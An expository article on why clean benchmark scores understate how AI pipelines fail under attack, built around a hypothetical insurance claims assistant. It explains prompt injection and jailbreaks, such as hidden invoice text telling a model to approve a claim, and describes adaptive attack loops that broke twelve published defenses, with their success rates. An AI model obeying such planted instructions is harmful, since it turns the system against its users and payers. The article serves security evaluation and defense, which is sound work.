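# Testing AI pipelines under attack: why clean benchmark scores understate deployment risk

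## Clean tests, adversarial tests and AI pipelines

An AI pipeline is a system in which two or more models, with their tools and filters, pass outputs to one another. Chowdhury and D'Souza (2026), in *SETA*, call this a compound AI system and note that engineers now build such systems even for uses where mistakes can kill people, such as autonomous driving and hospital diagnosis. The usual way to evaluate a pipeline is a *clean benchmark*, a test on inputs that nobody has altered or chosen to cause failure. In an *adversarial stress test*, the tester chooses or alters the inputs, within stated limits, to make the system fail. A pipeline can do very well on a clean benchmark and badly on a stress test, and the difference matters most where strangers can send the system content to read.

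### What a clean benchmark estimates

Suppose a test set holds 1,000 insurance claims with known correct outcomes, and a system gets 950 of them right. The 95% score describes those 1,000 claims, but people usually want to know how the system will do on next month's claims. According to Thomas, Block and Goldblum (2026), in *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem*, average performance on the test set is an unbiased estimate of average performance in use if the test examples and the later examples are independent draws from the same distribution (one source, with one mix of easy and hard cases). Random variation in which claims are drawn still moves the score, here by a little over one percentage point either way.

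In its February 2026 announcement *New Report*, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) distinguishes two ways to interpret a score. *Benchmark accuracy* is performance on the fixed set of questions, and *generalized accuracy* is performance across the wider population of similar questions. The margin of error is larger for generalized accuracy because chance also affects which questions are chosen. Even when two models clearly differ in benchmark accuracy, the evidence therefore may not show which has the higher generalized accuracy.

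Even generalized accuracy is an average over *similar* questions, so it doesn't show what kinds of mistakes were made. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) objects that standard accuracy metrics treat all failures as equivalent, whether an agent returns a result in the wrong format or deletes a production database. (An agent is software that prompts a model repeatedly and lets it act through tools.) The score in the example would be 95% whether the 50 wrong claims led to clumsy letters or payments to fraudsters.

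### Noise, natural change and adversaries

Inputs in deployment can differ from the test data in at least three ways, and a system that handles one may not handle the others.

*Random noise* is disturbance that nobody aims, such as grain in a scanned page, a typing error or a dropped connection. Image classifiers tolerate a good deal of it, and Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016) calculated how much in *Robustness of classifiers*. If *r* is the size of the smallest change to an image that flips the classifier's label, and *d* is the number of values that make up the image, a change in a random direction must be roughly √*d* times as large as *r* to flip the label. This holds only if the boundary between classes does not curve too sharply. A color picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so random noise must be several hundred times as large as the best-chosen change. In a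 space with that many dimensions, a random direction runs almost at right angles to the one that leads straight to the boundary, so nearly all of the noise fails to move the image toward it.

Partial control of the input is enough to remove most of that protection. Fawzi and colleagues also studied an attacker who can search for the worst change only within a randomly chosen subspace of *m* dimensions. The factor then falls to √(*d*/*m*), so control over 1% of the dimensions reduces it to 10, and a change of that size may still be too small for a person to notice. The formula applies to inputs made of continuous numbers. It does not carry over directly to text, because a sentence cannot be changed by an arbitrarily small amount.

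For agents, the nearest equivalent to noise is incidental disruption in their environment. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents under three kinds of disturbance: tools that timed out or returned errors, reordered data fields and changed interfaces, and requests reworded without changing their meaning. Their robustness score is accuracy under the disturbance divided by accuracy without it, capped at 1. The Princeton University comment, which draws on the same research, reports that agents often handle real infrastructure failures gracefully but go wrong when a user words the same request differently. Rabanser and colleagues explicitly exclude adversarial attacks, so a high robustness score is not evidence that an agent can resist them.

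*Natural change* happens when the source of the inputs changes. The insurer in the example would see it after a hailstorm, or when garages adopt a new invoice template. Thomas and colleagues describe an early handwriting-recognition contest at NIST in which Census workers wrote the training data and high-school students wrote the official test data. Systems with less than 1% error on held-out samples of the Census workers' writing did substantially worse on the students'. The held-out score was accurate for the Census workers' writing but did not predict performance on the official test.

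Performance also changes over time, though not always for the worse. Thomas and colleagues tested two versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 on examples from different years. Both versions did worse on more recent examples in a scientific citation task but better on more recent examples in a news task. Across tasks, old scores were poor predictors of later performance. On LiveCodeBench, a coding benchmark, the error in predicting next month's performance more than doubled as the evaluation aged from one month to twelve. *Drift Happens* (2026) similarly warns that a model can score well on held-out data from its training period but fail on later data.

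The users can change too. Seegmiller and Preum (2026), in *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, fine-tuned small open models on real chat prompts from one period, place or group of users. They then compared each model with a copy fine-tuned on prompts like those in the test. The mismatched models lost 73% of the comparisons on average, and 88% when the mismatch was between user groups. A language model judged the comparisons, and the figures are loss rates against a better-matched model, not error rates. They still show that a deployed model can do much worse than a better-matched one even when nobody is attacking it.

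A tester can measure the effects of both noise and natural change by sampling. Testing on recent claims, or on claims with simulated scanner grain, gives a new average that is about as trustworthy as the old one.

An adversary looks for the inputs that fail, so it no longer matters how rare those inputs are in ordinary traffic. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) illustrate this in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* with a system that fails once in a billion random trials. A tester who runs a million trials has just under a 0.1% chance of seeing even one failure, and so almost certainly can't distinguish the system from one that never fails. They observe that a few hundred or a few thousand samples are often enough to estimate an average, but that finding the worst case requires a search.

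The search need not be sophisticated. *Adversarial Machine Learning*, NIST's taxonomy of attacks (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), describes a study of a commercial phishing web page detector. Among 4,600 samples that the detector had marked as uncertain, researchers identified 100 adversarial ones. The attackers had mostly cropped, masked or blurred images. A single blurred logo could pass for noise, but a person blurred it to get past a filter and can try something else if the filter improves.

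### An insurer's claims assistant

Suppose an insurer runs an assistant for its claims handlers, the employees who process claims. A handler asks the assistant to settle a claim. A cheap model, the reader, summarizes the incoming documents. A strong model, the orchestrator, directs the work, compares the summary with the policy and decides the claim. A guard model checks the decision and blocks it if it looks harmful. If the guard lets the decision through, a payment tool sends the money.

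| Part | Input | How outsiders' text gets there |
|---|---|---|
| Reader | Claim forms, invoices, medical letters | Directly: claimants, garages and clinics write the documents |
| Orchestrator | The reader's summary and the policy | Inside the summary, if the reader repeats or acts on it |
| Guard model | The orchestrator's decision and reasons | Wherever the reasons quote or paraphrase the summary |
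| Payment tool | Payee, account number, amount | As details that the models copied from a document |

Outsiders can write only in the documents, but what they write can travel through the whole chain. It also looks more trustworthy by the time it reaches the orchestrator, which receives it in the reader's summary rather than in a stranger's invoice. Chowdhury and D'Souza describe how small faults in an upstream component can spread until the whole system fails, and point out that testing components in isolation misses faults that arise from their interaction.

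People do plant text for AI systems to find. In April 2026 Google reported on a search for instructions aimed at AI readers in Common Crawl, an archive that takes in two to three billion web pages a month. Most were pranks, attempts to influence search results, or attempts by site owners to steer summaries or keep AI agents away. The malicious cases were mostly crude, but their number rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* also reports findings from the security company Forcepoint, including a page with complete payment instructions for agents that can send money. Forcepoint's researchers consider an agent that can only summarize a low risk, and one that can process payments a high-impact target. One part of the insurer's assistant summarizes and another processes payments. These findings don't show how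 often attackers plant instructions in insurance documents, which a crawl of public websites would not contain.

### Terms for describing an attack

A *threat model* states what the attacker wants, knows and can change, and what resources the attacker has. For example, a claimant might want money for damage that never happened, know that software reads the file but not which models it uses, be able to alter only their own documents, and have twenty attempts. Carlini and colleagues treat the threat model as part of any claim that a defense works, because no experiment could properly refute the claim without one. Tests often differ most in how much they assume the attacker knows. Vassilev and colleagues call an attack *white-box* if the attacker has full knowledge of the system, and *black-box* if the attacker knows little or nothing about how it works and can at most send it queries.

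*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes jailbreaks from prompt injections by who is attacking whom. In a *jailbreak*, the user gets a model to produce something its developer forbids. For example, a claims handler might get the orchestrator to draft a forged repair estimate. In a *prompt injection*, a third party hides instructions in material the model reads, to turn it against its user's purpose. An invoice from a garage might contain text, invisible to the handler, that tells the model to approve the claim. Vassilev and colleagues call this *indirect* prompt injection because the attacker never interacts with the system directly. They trace it to a basic feature of generative models, which take in data and instructions through the same channel. Gavish (2026) writes in *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*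 that these attacks may require no action from the user, and that the problem can't be solved once and then set aside.

An attack is *static* if the attacker prepares it in advance and uses it unchanged against every system, as when a tester pastes the same fifty published injections into the files of five insurers. It is *adaptive* if the attacker revises it in response to the particular system and its defenses, as when the tester sees which invoices the guard model stops and rewrites the hidden text to get past it. A defense that stops static attacks can fail against adaptive ones, as Nasr and colleagues found for most of the twelve defenses they attacked.

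The *attack success rate* is the share of attacks, or of attacked tasks, in which the attacker reaches the goal. Suppose testers plant instructions in 200 claims and try each claim five times. The pipeline wrongly pays 30 of the claims at least once, and 40 of the 1,000 attempts succeed. The success rate is 15% per claim but 4% per attempt, so a rate means little unless its unit is stated.

### From image classifiers to agents

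Researchers had shown by 2004 that altered messages could fool simple spam filters. Research grew quickly after 2013, when groups led by Christian Szegedy and Battista Biggio independently found an effective way to compute such inputs using the model's own gradients, which measure how its output responds to small changes in the input. Szegedy's group named these inputs *adversarial examples*. In 2014 Ian Goodfellow and colleagues reduced the computation to a single step. Vassilev and colleagues recount that attacks on speech, video and text models followed. When language models became widespread, Nasr and colleagues write, researchers at first attacked them as though they were image classifiers. Those automated methods were slow and required a lot of computation, and as late as 2025 skilled people writing attacks by hand routinely did better. Attacks on agents can do more harm because a hijacked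 agent can take actions as well as answer questions.

The insurer's managers must decide whether to switch on an assistant that scored 95% on clean tests. They need to know why a pipeline that handles ordinary claims so well might still fail when a claimant chooses the input. They also need a way to test the whole pipeline under attack, from invoice to payment, and to know what the testers must report before anyone can judge how much weight to give the result.

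## Why a clean score does not limit the error under attack

The insurer's assistant got 950 of 1,000 ordinary claims right, an error rate of 5%. The rate can't be lower when claimants choose their inputs, because an attacker can always leave an input as it is. But the clean score doesn't limit how much higher the rate can be, because of how the two kinds of error are defined.

### Clean error and robust error

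Let *x* be an input, *y* its correct answer and *f*(*x*) the system's answer. For each *x*, let *A*(*x*) be the set of inputs that the attacker may put in its place, including *x* itself. Then:

*clean error* = average over inputs of [1 if *f*(*x*) ≠ *y*, otherwise 0]

*robust error* = average over inputs of [1 if *f*(*x*′) ≠ *y* for at least one *x*′ in *A*(*x*), otherwise 0]

Both formulas average over the same ordinary inputs, but clean error uses one version of each input, while robust error uses the worst version allowed. In research on images, *A*(*x*) usually contains every picture whose pixel values all stay within a small amount ε of the original, often 8/255 of the full range. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) notes that researchers have also studied rotations and smooth distortions, and that the right set depends on the domain.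 For the insurer, *f* would be the whole chain from reader to payment tool, and *A*(*x*) would contain every version of a file that a claimant could submit about the same damage.

The words "about the same damage" matter because robust error judges the output for every altered input against the original's correct answer, which makes sense only if the permitted changes leave that answer correct. Adding invisible text to an invoice does not change what the insurer owes, but adding a genuine second invoice may.

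Measuring robust error requires a search around every input. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) notes that computing it exactly for a neural network is in general NP-hard, so no known method is fast enough for large networks in the worst case. Testers instead run attacks and count the successes. This gives a lower bound on robust error, because a better attack might have worked where theirs failed. For some specially built networks, a proof can give an upper bound. In a *1-Lipschitz* network, for example, the outputs can't change by more than the input does, so if the top answer leads by enough, no small change to the input can overturn it.

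### Boundary error

Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, split robust error into two parts:

robust error = clean error + boundary error

*Boundary error* is the share of inputs that the system gets right but would get wrong after some change the attacker is permitted to make. The equation holds because robust error counts these inputs plus those the system already gets wrong, which the attacker can leave unchanged. The two groups do not overlap, and no other inputs count.

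In the insurer's test, the first term is 5%, from the 50 wrong claims. The second term depends on how many of the other 950 claims some permitted change would turn into errors, which the test didn't measure because it contained only one version of each claim. Robust error is 5% if none of the 950 can be turned into errors and 100% if all of them can, and the clean score is 95% either way. Testing another 100,000 ordinary claims would make the estimate of the first term more precise but would not help estimate the second.

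Some studies report boundary error in a slightly different form. *DecisionRobust* (2026) counts attack successes only among inputs that the model answered correctly before the attack. If every success is a wrong answer, the success rate equals boundary error divided by clean accuracy. A 20% success rate on the 950 claims that the insurer's model answered correctly would mean 190 newly wrong answers, a boundary error of 19% and a robust error of 24%.

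Each kind of attack also has its own boundary error. In the *DecisionRobust* tests, the model that best resisted small changes to text still failed on 11.4% of them, and planted instructions steered the same model to the attacker's chosen answer 55.3% of the time. The researchers selected the attacks using six other models, so these figures don't estimate how often a typical attack would work.

Zhang and colleagues also construct an extreme case in which the classifier with the better clean score does worse under attack. The inputs are numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1. Stripes of width ε divide this range, and the correct answer alternates between "negative" and "positive" from one stripe to the next. One classifier is *Bayes-optimal*, meaning that no classifier could have a lower clean error, and it gets every stripe right. The other ignores its input and always answers "positive".

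| Classifier | Clean error | Boundary error | Robust error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayes-optimal | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Always "positive" | 50% | 0% | 50% |

An attacker who can change a number by ε can always push it into a neighboring stripe, so the classifier that is perfect on clean inputs fails every time. A classifier that ignores its input is unaffected by such changes, but it isn't worth having because it is wrong half the time with or without an attacker.

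A critic could also fairly object that the definition counts correct answers as errors in this example. When the attacker moves a number into the next stripe, the correct answer changes, and the Bayes-optimal classifier gives the new one. The formula counts this as an error because it compares the output with the correct answer for the original number.

### A linear example

A system can fail almost as badly when the changes are too small to alter the right answer. Suppose a classifier sorts claims into "honest" and "suspicious" using 10,000 numerical features. It multiplies each feature by a weight of either +0.01 or −0.01 and adds up the results. The claim's score is this total, with its sign set so that a positive score means the classifier is correct. Suppose scores on ordinary claims are normally distributed with mean 3 and standard deviation 1. The classifier errs when the score falls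 below zero, which is three standard deviations below the mean, so its clean error is about 0.135%, or one claim in 740.

If every feature changes by 0.05, each change moves the score up or down by 0.01 × 0.05 = 0.0005. When the directions are random, the changes nearly cancel. Their sum has a standard deviation of only 0.0005 × √10,000 = 0.05, so the error rate barely changes. But if an attacker chooses every direction to lower the score, the changes add up and the score falls by 10,000 × 0.0005 = 5. The mean drops from 3 to −2, and the classifier is wrong about 98% of the time.

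| Change to each feature | Error, random directions | Error, chosen directions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.135% | 0.135% |
| 0.01 | 0.135% | 2.3% |
| 0.03 | 0.136% | 50% |
| 0.05 | 0.137% | 97.7% |

*Unique properties of adversarially trained linear classifiers on Gaussian data* (Hayes, 2020) gives the general rule that the worst change of size ε moves a linear score by ε times the sum of the weights' absolute values. Here that is 0.05 × 100 = 5. The chosen changes move the score 100 times as far as random ones typically do. With *d* = 10,000, this factor equals √*d*, the same factor that Fawzi and colleagues derived for images.

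No single change would look suspicious. If the features are independent and each has a standard deviation of 1, a change of 0.05 is a twentieth of a standard deviation. Each feature is shifted toward the correct side by only 0.03 on average, so a classifier that used just one would be right about 51% of the time. The full classifier is accurate because it adds up 10,000 of these weak signals, which also lets an attacker defeat it by changing every feature slightly.

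A classifier that uses a single strong feature, with a weight of 1, a mean of 3 on the correct side and a standard deviation of 1, has the same clean error of 0.135%. But a change of 0.05 in that feature lowers its score by only 0.05, so its error under attack is 0.16%. It is impossible to tell from a clean test of any size which of the two classifiers fails 98% of the time under attack.

The attacker in this example knows the sign of every weight and can alter every feature. With control over only 1,000 of the 10,000 features, the same attacker could lower the score by 0.5 and raise the error to 0.6%. The threat model specifies such limits, which determine what *A*(*x*) contains.

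Hayes warns against applying conclusions from such simple models to real data. In one of his experiments, a linear classifier trained against changes 20 times as large as the signal still reached 84.06% accuracy on clean data, when the best possible was 84.13%. A neural network trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten categories, did not keep its clean accuracy under such training. The linear example proves that a tiny clean error can accompany an enormous robust error, but only measurements can establish how often that happens.

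In early tests, ordinary neural networks did badly under attack. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, trained two undefended networks of different sizes to read handwritten digits. The networks scored 99.20% and 99.51% on clean images, but 59.83% and 86.01% under the same attack. The clean scores differed by only 0.3 percentage points, so a buyer comparing them would have missed the 26-point difference under attack. An undefended network for CIFAR-10 scored 93.81% on clean images and 0.00% on attacked ones.

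### Worst-case errors in a data pipeline

Random and chosen errors also differ in their effects when they enter earlier, in the training data. In *Stress-Testing ML Pipelines with Adversarial Data Corruption*, Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2025) built SAVAGE, a program that searches for the pattern of data errors that most damages a whole data pipeline. Here, a pipeline runs from data cleaning through training to the finished model, and need not contain several models that pass messages to one another. In most experiments, they corrupted only the training data and tested the resulting model on clean data.

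Zhu and colleagues start from the premise that real data errors are seldom random. For example, a lender may have no repayment history for the people most likely to default. In 398 public census tables, they used the other columns to try to predict which values would be missing. For 91% of the columns with missing values, the predictions scored above 0.9 on F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that penalizes both misses and false alarms.

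SAVAGE searches at two levels. The upper level uses *beam search* to choose which columns determine where errors fall. It starts with single columns, such as age or type of work, keeps the most damaging candidates, extends each with one more column, and stops when the damage no longer grows. For each candidate, the lower level uses *Bayesian optimization* to tune details such as which ages to affect and how often, choosing each new setting based on the results so far. At every trial, SAVAGE corrupts the data, reruns the entire pipeline and records the final score. Because it treats the pipeline as a black box, it also works on cleaning steps that have no gradients. The user can cap the share of rows affected and exclude patterns that would never occur in practice.

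Zhu and colleagues tested SAVAGE on automated data cleaning, methods for making predictions fairer, and methods for estimating how uncertain a prediction is. The data covered incomes, resignations, credit card defaults, police stops, mortgages and diabetes. They report that structured errors in about 5% of the data can severely harm a model, far more than random errors do.

The direct comparison between SAVAGE and random errors starts with 10% of rows affected. The task was to predict from census data who earns more than $50,000, and the measure was AUC, the chance that the model ranks a random high earner above a random low earner (0.5 is guesswork). The worst of 100 random corruptions left logistic regression, a simple linear model, with an AUC of 0.85, while SAVAGE lowered it to 0.58. Two established gradient-based attacks on training data lowered it only to 0.83 and 0.79. With half the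 rows affected, the AUC was still 0.85 under random errors but fell to 0.42 under SAVAGE, which is worse than guessing.

Error patterns designed by experts also understated the possible damage. An earlier benchmark, Shades-of-Null, contains expert-designed patterns of missing values. On a diabetes data set with 10% of rows affected, the model's F1 fell from 0.95 to 0.88 under the experts' pattern and to 0.81 under SAVAGE's. With 30% affected, it fell to 0.87 under the experts' pattern and 0.36 under SAVAGE's. SAVAGE had removed values for people who had diabetes, no family history of it, and at most two pregnancies. The experts had not considered patterns in which whether a value is missing depends on the diagnosis that the model must predict.

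The search also broke a statistical guarantee. *Conformal prediction* gives each prediction a range that should contain the true answer with a stated frequency. Zhu and colleagues used a version designed for missing data and set that frequency to 95%. After SAVAGE removed about a fifth of the values in one training column, the ranges contained the true answer only 89% of the time. The guarantee assumes that, given the other data, whether a value is missing does not depend on the true answer, and SAVAGE could choose errors that violated this assumption.

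These results show that random corruption is a poor substitute for a search, even in a pipeline with several processing steps. A search can also miss the worst pattern, so the worst possible damage is at least as great as what SAVAGE finds. The results don't show how often such damaging patterns arise, and no attacker produced them. If the insurer retrains a model on last year's claims, a clean test from before the retraining cannot detect errors in the new data. A test afterward will reveal the damage only if the test claims are free of the same errors, which is unlikely if they come from the same files.

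### Does robustness cost accuracy?

The main method for reducing boundary error is *adversarial training*. At each step, an algorithm searches for the most damaging permitted version of each training example, and the network learns from that version. This reduces robust error, but researchers soon noticed that it tended to lower clean accuracy, even though boundary error and clean error are separate terms. *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (2018) compared 18 image classifiers trained without this method and found a related pattern, in which smaller changes were enough to fool the more accurate ones.

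Tsipras and colleagues argued that the conflict may be unavoidable and proved that it is for one simple kind of data. Each input has one strong feature that the attacker can't reverse and that points to the correct answer 95% of the time. It also has many weak features, like those in the linear example. Together they almost always point to the correct answer, but small changes can reverse them all.

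Suppose a classifier is 99% accurate on such data. In 5 of every 100 inputs the strong feature points the wrong way, and the classifier can get at most one of these wrong. When the strong and weak features disagree, it must therefore follow the weak ones at least four times in five. An attacker then takes the other 95 inputs and reverses their weak features. These altered inputs look exactly like the disagreements above, so the classifier follows the reversed features at least four times in five and gets at most 19 of the 95 right.

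If the strong feature is right with probability *p* and clean accuracy is at least 1 − *δ*, accuracy under attack is at most *δp*/(1 − *p*). With *p* = 0.95, a clean accuracy of 99% allows at most 19% under attack, and 96% allows at most 76%. A classifier that uses only the strong feature scores 95% both on clean data and under attack. The conflict comes from the data's distribution, so extra training data can't remove it. If real tasks are like this, a very high clean score suggests that a model is vulnerable to attack.

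Yang and colleagues replied that the categories in real image data are well separated. They measured the distance between each picture and the nearest picture of a different category. In CIFAR-10, the smallest such distance in the training set was 0.212, while attackers are typically allowed changes of up to 0.031 on the same scale. (In two other data sets, they first set aside a few duplicate or very noisy pictures.) They then proved that if categories are at least 2*r* apart, some classifier is both perfectly accurate and immune to changes smaller than *r*. This classifier assigns each input to the category whose nearest possible member is closest, and a change smaller than *r* can't bring an input closer to another category than to its own. Neither the overlapping bell curves in Tsipras and colleagues' proof nor the touching stripes of Zhang and colleagues have this separation. Yang and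 colleagues concluded that the trade-off is "not intrinsic" to image classification.

Their proof shows that a good classifier exists, but not how to find it in practice. The construction requires knowing every possible member of each category, and a training set contains only a sample. Yang and colleagues themselves blame current training methods. Their adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network did about 50 percentage points worse on attacked test images than on attacked training images, so most of the robustness it learned did not carry over to new images. Dropout, a standard technique that switches off random parts of a network during training, narrowed the gap. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* reaches a similar conclusion and emphasizes the amount of training data. Raghunathan and colleagues, whose work Hayes summarizes, found that adversarial training can hurt clean accuracy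 even where the best classifier is both accurate and robust, and that adding unlabeled data helps.

*Trustworthy AI Suffers from Invariance Conflicts and Causality is The Solution* (2026) blames shortcuts. Models reach high accuracy partly through correlations that hold only in the environment the data came from. The paper proposes relying on features that cause the outcome, since these stay predictive when conditions change, which resembles keeping the strong feature and dropping the weak ones. This would make a model more dependable in new conditions, but dropping a shortcut that works on the clean benchmark still lowers the clean score. The proposal therefore shifts the goal from clean accuracy to accuracy in new conditions more than it removes the tradeoff between them.

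Part of the remaining error under attack may come from the test itself. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) trained networks of many sizes on up to hundreds of millions of synthetic images. Their best network scored 93.68% on clean CIFAR-10 images and 73.71% on attacked ones. From the trend, they predicted that accuracy under attack would level off near 90%, regardless of computing power. They then showed three team members and GPT-4 the 2,629 attacked images that had fooled the network, and judged 727 of them invalid. In some of these, the attack had blurred the object beyond recognition, and in others it had produced a clear picture of something else. Excluding the invalid images raised the network's score on attacked images to 79.49%.

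A panel of three colleagues is very small, but the finding exposes a gap in the separation argument. Yang and colleagues measured distances between pictures in the data sets, which contain no attacked pictures. The classifier in their proof would still answer "horse" for an altered picture in which people no longer see a horse, and the formula for robust error would count that answer as correct.

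Defenses have improved a great deal since the dispute began. In 2019 Zhang and colleagues raised robust accuracy from about 47% to about 57% with TRADES, a training method that penalizes clean error and boundary error separately. The most robust CIFAR-10 model in *VanillaBench*, a comparison by Bunzel (July 2026), scores 93.6% on clean images and 75.28% under attack. Its clean error is 6.4% and its boundary error is 18.3%, which add up to a 24.7% error under attack. Even a leading defended model therefore fails almost four times as often under attack as on clean images.

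Bunzel compared 186 adversarially trained models with ordinary ones. The leading adversarially trained model on CIFAR-10 is 5.9 points less accurate on clean images than the best ordinary model. Part of this gap could come from differences in design, so Bunzel also matched models by architecture. The average gap in clean accuracy then ranged from 3.5 to 17.5 points across four groups of tests, or from 4 to 14 when only exact matches counted. A few adversarially trained models beat their ordinary counterparts, but by no more than 0.4 points. The gap has been shrinking. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, the average adversarially trained model trailed the best ordinary one by 25 points in 2019 and by 14 in 2024.

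The comparison includes no robust model newer than 2024, and about half of its architecture matches are approximate. It also doesn't establish whether the trade-off between clean and attacked accuracy is inherent, since someone may yet find a way to avoid it. Work on reducing it continues. *Robust Alignment* (2026) reports a better balance than nine recent methods on CIFAR-100, a harder 100-category dataset. But it ranks methods by the mean of clean and attacked accuracy, so the ranking doesn't show which of the two a method lowered. Bunzel reports the two figures separately for that reason.

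Most of this evidence concerns images and changes of limited size, whereas the insurer's assistant reads text. Attack search works differently against language models, but their ability on ordinary tasks is still a weak guide to how well they resist attack. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports on a large public competition to hijack agents through planted instructions. Within Anthropic's Claude 4.5 family, since superseded, the more capable models resisted better, with attacks succeeding in 0.5% of chats with Opus, 1.0% with Sonnet and 1.3% with Haiku. But across developers, resistance depended more on the model family and its training than on scores in a test of advanced science questions. These rates are averages over the attacks contestants happened to try, so none of them is a robust error.

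## Attackers who adapt and try again

Real attackers try more than once and change attacks that fail. Tests that use a fixed set of attacks or score only single attempts can therefore make a system look safer than it is.

### How an adaptive attack works

Nasr and colleagues describe adaptive attacks on language models as a loop with four steps. The attacker proposes candidate inputs, scores how close each one came to the goal, selects the most promising, and updates the method for producing the next batch. The loop repeats until an input works or the budget runs out.

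Suppose someone testing the insurer's assistant submits 20 versions of an invoice that contains hidden text. The reader leaves the hidden text out of 17 summaries and repeats it in the other three, but the orchestrator does not act on it. A static test would end there, with 20 failed attacks recorded. An adaptive tester would modify the three versions that got further, and one of the new variants may reach the guard model in the next round.

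Suppose an attack must get past the reader, the orchestrator and the guard, and each is vulnerable to one of 20 possible variations. Only one of the 20 × 20 × 20 = 8,000 combinations works. A tester who learns only whether the insurer paid may have to try them all, but one who can see which part stopped each attempt can find the weaknesses one at a time, in at most 60 tries. Real weaknesses don't separate this neatly, but a tester who sees more of the system usually needs far fewer attempts.

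Even black-box attackers differ in how much feedback they get. Nasr and colleagues distinguish attackers who see the probabilities the model assigns to possible outputs from those who see only the final output. A dishonest claimant would see less than either, perhaps only a letter with the decision on the claim.

The researchers tried four ways of running the loop:

- *Gradient methods* use the model's internal gradients to estimate which changes to the text would help. They work well on images but are unreliable on text, where a small change of wording can have a large and unpredictable effect.
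- *Reinforcement learning* trains one language model to attack another. The attacking model suggests inputs, receives a score for each, and adjusts its own weights to produce more of what scored well.
- *Search* needs no gradients. The researchers used a genetic algorithm, which keeps the best candidates in a population and asks a language model to produce variations on them.
- *Human red-teaming* relies on people who attack the system by trial and error. More than 500 took part in an online competition.

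### The precedent in image classification

Research on image classifiers had the same problem years earlier. Researchers regularly broke defenses published at leading conferences, using variants of simple, known attacks. Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner showed in 2017 that an attacker could fool both a classifier and a separate detector for altered images at the same time. Training on a fixed set of altered images also failed quickly against new ones. Only adversarial training that searched for new altered images at every step gave meaningful protection, and only against the kinds of attack used in the search.

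Testers of image classifiers could use a program that needed little compute and attacked most defenses better than any person could. But against language models, one widely used gradient method, GCG, takes 256,000 queries (500 steps of 512 queries each) to optimize a suffix of only 20 tokens (words or pieces of words). Nasr and colleagues think the number of queries required helps explain why so many researchers test their defenses on published lists of old attacks, or run a generic attack program with limited compute. They consider adaptive testing worse for language models than it was for image classifiers a decade earlier.

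### Twelve defenses under adaptive attack

Nasr and colleagues tested how much this mattered by attacking 12 published defenses in October 2025. In their original evaluations, most of these defenses had attack success rates near zero. The researchers kept each defense's original test procedure where they could, added some benchmarks, and chose the attack they thought most likely to work against each one. They also checked the successful attacks by hand to make sure none had merely exploited a flaw in the automatic scoring.

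| Defense | How it works | Success of the adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks the trusted text and tells the model to attend to it | Over 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | Over 95% |
| RPO | Adds a prompt optimized to resist known jailbreaks | 98% |
| Circuit Breakers | Trains the model to resist jailbreaks | 100% |
| StruQ | Trains the model to resist injections | Every case tested |
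| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model to resist injections in agent tasks | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Separate models that detect attacks | Over 90% each |
| PIGuard | Separate model that detects attacks | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | Checks whether the input stops a model from repeating a secret key | Every case tested |
| MELON | Reruns the task without the user's request and compares the actions | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the method |

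Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching give the cleanest comparison, because the researchers ran both kinds of attack on AgentDojo, a benchmark of agent tasks. The benchmark's ready-made attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time, while an adaptive search succeeded more than 95% of the time against both defenses. MetaSecAlign's developers had reported a 2% attack success rate on the static version of AgentDojo, where the adaptive search reached 96%. The static scores gave almost no indication of how these defenses would fare against a determined attacker.

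The defenses failed for different reasons. Prompt Sandwiching restates the user's task, which does little against an injection worded as a step in that task. The detectors were trained to recognize text that looks like an attack, but many of the successful injections looked like ordinary office instructions. A stricter detector would have caught more of them, but it would also have blocked more harmless text.

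MELON's protection depends partly on secrecy. The defense assumes that a planted instruction will cause the same action whether or not the user's request is present. The search found injections that acted only when the request was present, and it did so without any information about the defense. Giving the attacker a full description of MELON raised the success rate from 76% to 95%, so secrecy stopped only about one in five of the attacks that would otherwise have worked.

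On a selected subset of scenarios and defenses, automated search succeeded in 69% of cases, while the human contestants collectively succeeded in all of them. The comparison somewhat favors the contestants, since a scenario counted as broken if any one of hundreds of people broke it. The competition also produced 265 successful attacks on Spotlighting, 178 on Prompt Sandwiching and 69 on MELON. Without the number of attempts, these counts don't show that MELON was the hardest of the three to break.

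Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers a large amount of computing power so that the results would reflect the strength of the defense, not the attacker's lack of resources. In their view, nobody should call a defense secure if a cluster of ordinary graphics processors can defeat it in 24 hours. That is a reasonable standard for someone publishing a defense. But they did not set out to measure how difficult the attacks were, so an insurer worried about inflated repair bills can't learn from the study how many attackers with much less computing power would have succeeded.

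The percentages also don't rank the defenses, because the tasks, models and attacks differed from one defense to the next. PIGuard's 71% does not make it better than Circuit Breakers with 100%. The 12 defenses are not a random sample either, as the researchers picked them to cover a range of techniques. The results do show that near-zero scores on static tests were a poor guide to how most of these defenses would hold up against attackers who adapt. Nasr and colleagues still think detectors are worth using, because they are easy to install and stop unsophisticated attacks. They add that no experiment can prove a defense robust, and that a good evaluation can at most try hard to break it and fail.

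### Success within *k* attempts

An attacker can also gain by simply trying again. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so an attack that fails once may succeed the next time without any change. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and the attempts are independent, the probability that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds is

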